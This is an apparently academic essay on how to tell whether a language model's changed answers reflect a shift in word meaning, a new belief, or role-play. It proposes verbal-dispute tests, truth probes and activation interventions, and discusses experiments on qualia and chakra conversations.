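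We can write a speaker's answer to a yes/no question S as

answer(S) = B( M(S) )

where M(S) is the claim that S asks about, as the speaker understands it, and B is "yes" if she accepts that claim and "no" if she rejects it. An interpreter hears only the answer. Suppose a language model first says "no" and later "yes" to "Do you experience qualia?" It may have come to accept that it has subjective experiences, which is a change in B. Or "qualia" may now stand for any internal state that affects a program's output, which is a change in M. The model may have accepted all along that it has states of that kind.

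Under Davidson's principle of charity, an interpreter must begin by assuming that most of a speaker's beliefs are true. Herrmann and Levinstein (2024) note in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* that we would apply the principle first to obvious matters, such as whether it is raining, and not to monetary policy. After the conversations about consciousness and chakras, Gemma still answered general science questions well. We therefore have good reason to think that "sound" and "vacuum" meant what they had before, and we can concentrate on a few doubtful words.

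We should not charitably interpret every mistake as a change of meaning. A proposed new meaning has to fit the other sentences that contain the word. We could make "Doctors can see chakras on an X-ray" true by taking "chakras" to mean vertebrae, but then we should also expect the model to generate the claims that chakras are made of bone and that a surgeon can fuse two of them.

Experimenters have some advantages over Quine's linguist. Herrmann and Levinstein point out that experimenters can read and alter a model's activations, and that a model starts each new conversation in the same state. Experimenters can also copy a conversation up to a certain point and ask each test question in a separate copy, so no question influences the answer to another.

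### The explanations and what they predict

Suppose a model's answers and its probe scores both change during a conversation. A word may have a new referent, the model may have a new belief about the old referent, or the model may be playing a role. The probe may also have stopped measuring truth, which could explain the change in scores but not the change in answers. More than one of these explanations can be true at once, since a model may play a character who uses the word differently.

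The table gives predictions for a model that has switched from "no" to "yes" about experiencing qualia. In the column for a new referent, "qualia" now means any internal state that affects output, and the model can tell the new sense from the old one. The table leaves out the failed probe because that explanation predicts no change in the answers.

| Test | New referent | New belief | Role |
|---|---|---|---|
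| Ask about subjective experience without using "qualia" | "No", as before | "Yes" | "Yes", if the character would say so |
| Ask whether the earlier denial was true | "Yes, in the sense I meant then" | "No" | Whatever suits the character |
| Ask about qualia in the ordinary sense | "No" | "Yes" | "Yes", unless the question ends the role |
| Ask whether a thermostat has qualia | "Yes" | Probably "no", as before | Depends on the character |
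| End the role without giving any evidence | No change | No change | Back to "no" |
| Give evidence against subjective experience without ending the role | "That isn't what I meant" | Towards "no" | Little change, unless it would persuade the character |

The first test adapts a method that Chalmers devised for disputes between people. The other tests, as stated here, are also proposals. Lampinen and colleagues ran a correction test that combines the last two, but they did not run the other four.

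### Asking again without the word

Chalmers, in *Verbal Disputes* (2011), starts with an example from the philosopher William James. A man walks around a tree while a squirrel on the trunk keeps to the far side, always facing him. People who agree about these movements may still argue about whether the man goes round the squirrel. He does if "going round" means passing to its north, east, south and west, but not if it means passing in front of it, beside it and behind it. Once they separate the two senses, they have nothing left to argue about.

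In Chalmers's method of elimination, the parties to a dispute stop using the disputed term and look for a sentence without it that they still disagree about. Their disagreement over that sentence must be part of the original dispute. If they find one, the dispute isn't just about the word, and if they can't, it probably is. People who disagree about whether O.J. Simpson is a murderer can stop using "murderer" and still disagree about whether he attacked his ex-wife with a knife. People who disagree about whether Pluto is a planet may find nothing further to disagree about once they stop using "planet".

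When the dispute is about what something is, Chalmers recommends replacing the word with numbered versions. In a dispute about free will, "freedom₁" might be the ability to do what one wants, and "freedom₂" the ability to be the ultimate origin of one's choices. For the model, "qualia₁" could mean subjective qualities of experience, and "qualia₂" internal states that affect output. If the model says both before and after the conversation that it lacks qualia₁ and has qualia₂, but changes its answer about "qualia", the change is probably verbal. If its answer about qualia₁ changes, the change is more than verbal.

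The test is easy to apply to "strawberry". After the user announces a product with that name, the experimenter asks whether people can eat the red fruit that goes into jam. The model will still answer "yes" if the word has a new referent, but it might answer "no" if it has instead changed its beliefs about the fruit. Park and colleagues use the product only as an illustration, and their experiments on grids and rings do not include this test.

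"Qualia" is a harder case. Chalmers discusses a dispute about whether mice are conscious. If the parties stop using "conscious", they can still ask whether mice have experiences, or whether there is something it is like to be a mouse, but these phrases express much the same idea. If they give up those phrases too, they may have no words left to state a real disagreement. Chalmers calls this vocabulary exhaustion and says such a dispute has reached bedrock. He thinks this happens only with a few very basic concepts, such as consciousness, existence and moral obligation.

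If the model claims to have qualia but still denies having experiences of any kind, this is good evidence that only "qualia" has changed meaning. If it now claims to have experiences too, it may have a new belief, but the conversation may also have given "experience" and "feel" new meanings. An experimenter could then ask it whether hurting the model matters more than breaking a thermostat. Someone who thinks the model has experiences in the ordinary sense would usually say yes. But the answer is only suggestive, since people also disagree about the moral consequences of having experiences.

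Lampinen and colleagues' results give some evidence that a change in the meaning of "qualia" alone wasn't responsible. Accuracy on the consciousness questions fell by 50 percentage points, so at least half of the answers went from correct to incorrect. For "qualia" alone to explain this, at least half of the questions would have to contain the word. They report one accuracy figure for the whole set, without separate figures for questions with and without "qualia".

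The chakras conversation is a clearer case because it also made Gemma less accurate about its own identity. A new meaning for "chakra" would not explain this, but playing a chatbot that claims to be a god would.

### Asking about earlier answers and the ordinary sense

When a word's meaning changes, a speaker can usually stand by what she said before. If "strawberry" has taken on a new meaning and the user reminds the model that it said strawberries grow on low plants, the model should answer that this was true of the fruit. If the model has instead learned that it was wrong, it should withdraw the earlier claim. Philosophers have proposed the same test for a woman who discovers that Aristotle did not write the *Republic*.

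The test works less well if the speaker has not noticed the change. Someone who has moved to Twin Earth will eventually use "water" for the liquid there, even when she reports what she said as a child. She might then withdraw an earlier statement that was true in its original sense. Similarly, a model that now reads "qualia" in the new sense might say that its earlier denial of qualia was false. Withdrawing a statement is therefore weaker evidence that a belief has changed than saying "I meant something else then" is that a meaning has changed.

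Asking about the word's ordinary sense has a similar weakness. The experimenter might ask the model what philosophers mean by "qualia", and then whether it has qualia in that sense. If the model defines the word correctly and answers "no", that suggests it was using the word differently before. A "yes" counts against a new meaning, but it fits both a change of belief and a role the model is playing. The model's explanation of its own words is not decisive, since a character that claims to be conscious may also claim to have meant the word literally.

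The conversation itself may provide evidence. A user who announces that Strawberry is a phone has given the model a reason to use the word differently. A conversation that flatters the model about its inner life, without suggesting a new sense of "qualia", gives it much less reason to do so. Experimenters could remove any passages that redefine the word and replay the rest. If the answers still change, the redefinition was not needed for the change. If they stop changing, the experimenters should remove unrelated passages of the same length instead in a separate replay, to check that shortening the conversation is not responsible.

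### Separating evidence from role

Lampinen and colleagues added a correction to the chakras conversation, and it partly reversed the change in the scores. This result does not separate belief from role, because the correction both put the model in the role of a critic and stated that the model's earlier claims had been misleading.

An experiment could separate a change of belief from a change of role by using four versions of the exchange. In the first, the user gives evidence about chakras but keeps the role going. In the second, she ends the role without discussing chakras. In the third, she does both, and in the fourth, she makes a neutral remark of about the same length. If the model's answers change only when she gives evidence, it had probably acquired a new belief. If ending the role is enough to change them, there is little reason to think it had.

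The scripted argument in which Gemma's scores rose and fell has a similar problem. Each change of side came with a new message defending that side, so the role and the arguments changed together. An experimenter could keep the messages in the same order and swap the labels showing which ones came from the model. If the scores depend on the arguments, they should stay roughly the same, but if they depend on the role, they should swap with the labels. A believer might give more weight to arguments she had made herself, so a small difference would not prove much.

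Herrmann and Levinstein consider how beliefs should be related over time. On the standard Bayesian view, someone who learns E should adopt the probabilities she previously gave to everything on the supposition that E is true:

P₁(H) = P₀(H | E)

This makes the belief explanation's prediction more precise. A change of topic, tone or speaker should affect the model's probability for H only to the extent that it is evidence about H. Herrmann and Levinstein think it is too early to require a model's states to satisfy the formula in order to count as beliefs, but they suggest that some beliefs should stay stable within a single context.

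With people, we can discourage acting by paying for accuracy. Herrmann and Levinstein describe a scheme based on the Brier score. A person announces a probability x for some claim and receives 1 − (1 − x)² dollars if the claim is true and 1 − x² dollars if it is false. If her real probability is p, her expected payment is

p[1 − (1 − x)²] + (1 − p)(1 − x²) = 1 − p + p² − (x − p)²

The last term is zero only when x = p, so she does best by reporting what she thinks. An actor playing a flat-Earther may privately think there is a 1% chance that the Earth is flat. If he stays in character and announces 99%, he can expect to earn about 96 cents less per question than if he answered honestly. A language model can't receive the money, and we don't know that it would care about it. A model told that it will earn points for accuracy might take this as a cue to play a careful expert, so its answers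 could change even if it had no beliefs apart from the role.

### Using the word in new tasks

If "strawberry" has a new meaning in the model's usage, the model should be able to use the word that way in sentences and tasks it hasn't been shown. The user might announce a phone called Strawberry, talk about travel for a while, and then ask the model to sort a packing list of "my Strawberry", "charger" and "sandwiches" into food and electronics. Putting "my Strawberry" with the sandwiches would suggest that the model was using the older meaning.

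We learn little from a model's failure unless the model can do the task in other circumstances. Lepori and colleagues gave models the coordinates of words on a grid. They also tried adding examples of correctly completed tasks, in case the prompt had not made clear that the list of words was relevant to the question, but the models still did poorly. For the packing list, an experimenter could give the phone an invented name such as "Blicket" instead of "Strawberry". If the model puts Blicket with the electronics but Strawberry with the food, the familiar word is causing the difficulty.

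New tasks can also help to separate belief from role. After the chakras conversation, a user might ask for a quiz for radiography students, with an answer key. A model that believed chakras appear on X-rays should include that claim in the key. A model that had only been playing a spiritual teacher might drop it, because the new task needs a different kind of writer. But a model that kept the claim might still be playing the role.

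### What a probe has to show

Harding proposed in 2023 that a pattern of activations represents a property if it meets three conditions. The pattern must carry information about the property (*information*), the model must use that information to do its task (*use*), and the pattern must be able, in principle, to represent the property incorrectly (*misrepresentation*). Harding was concerned with properties such as whether a noun is singular or plural, but we can apply the conditions to truth as well.

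A successful probe shows that the activations carry information, but this is a weak condition. Suppose half the claims in a test are true, and a probe classifies a proportion a of the true claims, and the same proportion of the false ones, correctly. Its classification then carries

I = 1 + a log₂ a + (1 − a) log₂ (1 − a)

bits of information about each claim. A probe that is right 95% of the time gives about 0.71 bits, and so does one that is right 5% of the time, because we can reverse its answers. Guessing gives none. When the scores for chakras flip, the activations may therefore carry as much information about the truth as before. The information condition does not tell us whether the model now represents false claims as true or has changed how it represents truth.

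The misrepresentation condition concerns this difference. The activations misrepresent the claim about chakras if the direction still represents truth and the model has a false belief, but they may be correct if the direction now represents what the character would say. *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2024) explains that the philosopher Fred Dretske's notion of information rules out such errors, because a state can carry the information that something is so only if it is so. A theory that allows false beliefs therefore needs a different notion of information, or must add something to Dretske's.

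Harding includes misrepresentation among the conditions for representation because it should explain a system's failures, just as correct representation explains its successes. *Representation in large language models* (2025) objects that neither explains anything on its own, so a test for representation can leave the condition out. Herrmann and Levinstein also consider it unnecessary for their purposes, because anything that represents truth could assign the wrong truth value. They may all be right about the definition, but an experimenter who wants to explain a flipped score still has to find out whether it is an error about chakras or a correct record of something else.

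Herrmann and Levinstein want a representation of belief to be accurate, coherent, uniform across subjects and useful to the model. In an earlier paper, they showed that existing probes fell short. One research group had trained probes on simple claims such as "Penguins can fly", without negations such as "Penguins cannot fly". When Levinstein and Herrmann added negations to a set of common facts, accuracy dropped from over 80% to between 40% and 60%. Even with negations included, a probe trained on uncontroversial facts might detect another property that correlates with truth, such as being easy to check online.

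Some researchers train a probe without labels for which claims are true. Contrast-Consistent Search looks for a direction that gives consistent answers, so that a claim and its negation do not both count as true. Levinstein and Herrmann found that this method was also fragile, because other properties are as consistent as truth, such as being true in some imagined world. Consistent scores therefore can't show whether the model believes a character's claims or only represents them as true for the character.

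Lampinen and colleagues also tried Contrast-Consistent Search on Gemma. They ran it 100 times and kept the 70 runs that classified at least 90% of the held-out general questions correctly when no conversation came before them. After a conversation, these probes often did worse than chance on questions about its topic, and many did worse than chance even on general facts. Probe failure is a reasonable explanation, since Gemma itself still answered the general questions well.

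The probes in the main experiments remained reliable on general facts. Herrmann and Levinstein's uniformity requirement applies to the chakra result. If a model uses one dimension for truth but reverses its direction for certain subjects, they count this as two ways of encoding truth. Gemma may have encoded a false belief about chakras in the usual way or a true one in the reverse way, and either would produce the same negative margin.

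The direction an experimenter finds may depend on the wording of the prompts, even before a conversation begins. Noël (2026), in *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt*, compared 36 ways of building a direction for whether a model recognises that it is being tested. Directions built with the same wording from different halves of the test items were almost identical, with a cosine similarity of 0.9995, but the average across different wordings was only 0.37. Noël did not study truth, so these figures may not carry over. Still, anyone who claims that a truth direction has changed should build it from several wordings both before and after the conversation. They should also train the same kind of probe on random labels, to measure how much of its success comes from the probe itself.

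### Intervening on the representation

Changing the activations can test whether the model uses them. Herrmann and Levinstein imagine a model that advises someone going out in the rain to take an umbrella. An experimenter shifts the activations for "Umbrellas help keep people dry" towards falsity. If the model now recommends a newspaper instead, it was probably using this representation to choose its advice. This is better evidence of belief than a changed answer to "Do umbrellas keep people dry?", because the model has drawn a practical conclusion from the changed claim.

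The same test could help with chakras. After the conversation, the experimenter shifts the model's representation of a false claim about chakras towards the side the probe classifies as false, then asks for advice that depends on the claim. The model should stop relying on the claim if the direction still represents truth, and rely on it more if the encoding has reversed for this subject. The steering experiment with Gemma had a reversed effect like this, which makes a change of encoding more plausible, but it altered activations before the answer, not the ones the main probes had read.

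For "strawberry", an experimenter could copy the activations at the word from a text that announces the phone into the sentence "I left my strawberry on the train". If the model continues with a call to the lost-property office about a missing phone, the copied activations carry the new use, and the model can apply it outside the announcement. A useful control would be a text about a phone company that decorates its boxes with strawberries, which also connects the word with phones but still uses it to refer to the fruit. The activations might move in a similar direction in both cases, so the experimenter should check whether the model treats the strawberry as something to charge or something to eat.

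A changed pattern is not enough to show that anything has a new referent. Park and colleagues mention that earlier experiments with people, which used pictures instead of words, gave very similar results. But learning which picture tends to come next does not make a picture of an apple depict a square on a grid.

### What the tests cannot settle

Chalmers describes a version of the squirrel dispute in which both people defer to their community about what "go round" means. If the community uses the phrase in only one sense, both people mean the same thing by it, and at least one of them is mistaken about its meaning. The dispute is still verbal, because it would disappear if they agreed about the meaning. The method of elimination can therefore show that a disagreement comes from a word without showing that the word has two referents.

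Suppose a model passes every test for a new meaning of "qualia", consistently applies the word to thermostats and still denies having subjective experiences. We could say that in the model's usage "qualia" now refers to internal states, or that it still refers to subjective qualities and the model, like Burge's patient with "arthritis", is mistaken about what the word applies to. More measurements of the activations would not help us choose, since both descriptions allow the same activations.

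If externalism is true, whether a word has changed its meaning depends partly on its history and on how other people use it. We would also need to know whether the user proposed the new sense, whether the model's answers depend on that proposal, and perhaps whether both kept to it. With "strawberry", the announcement is a reason to favour the new referent. If a conversation merely drifts into talk of machine feelings, nothing similar supports a new referent for "qualia", so the ordinary meaning is a better starting point.

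Davidson accepted that more than one interpretation may fit all the evidence, and compared this to recording a temperature in either Celsius or Fahrenheit. The comparison works if the interpretations differ only in how they divide the same facts between belief and meaning. Chalmers similarly thinks that once people agree on everything they can say without the disputed word, the remaining question usually doesn't matter unless they are interested in language itself. Someone who wants to know whether a model claims to have subjective experiences can therefore stop once its answers are clear without the word "qualia". To find out what "qualia" refers to when the model uses it, she would also have to decide how much the word's history and its other users count.
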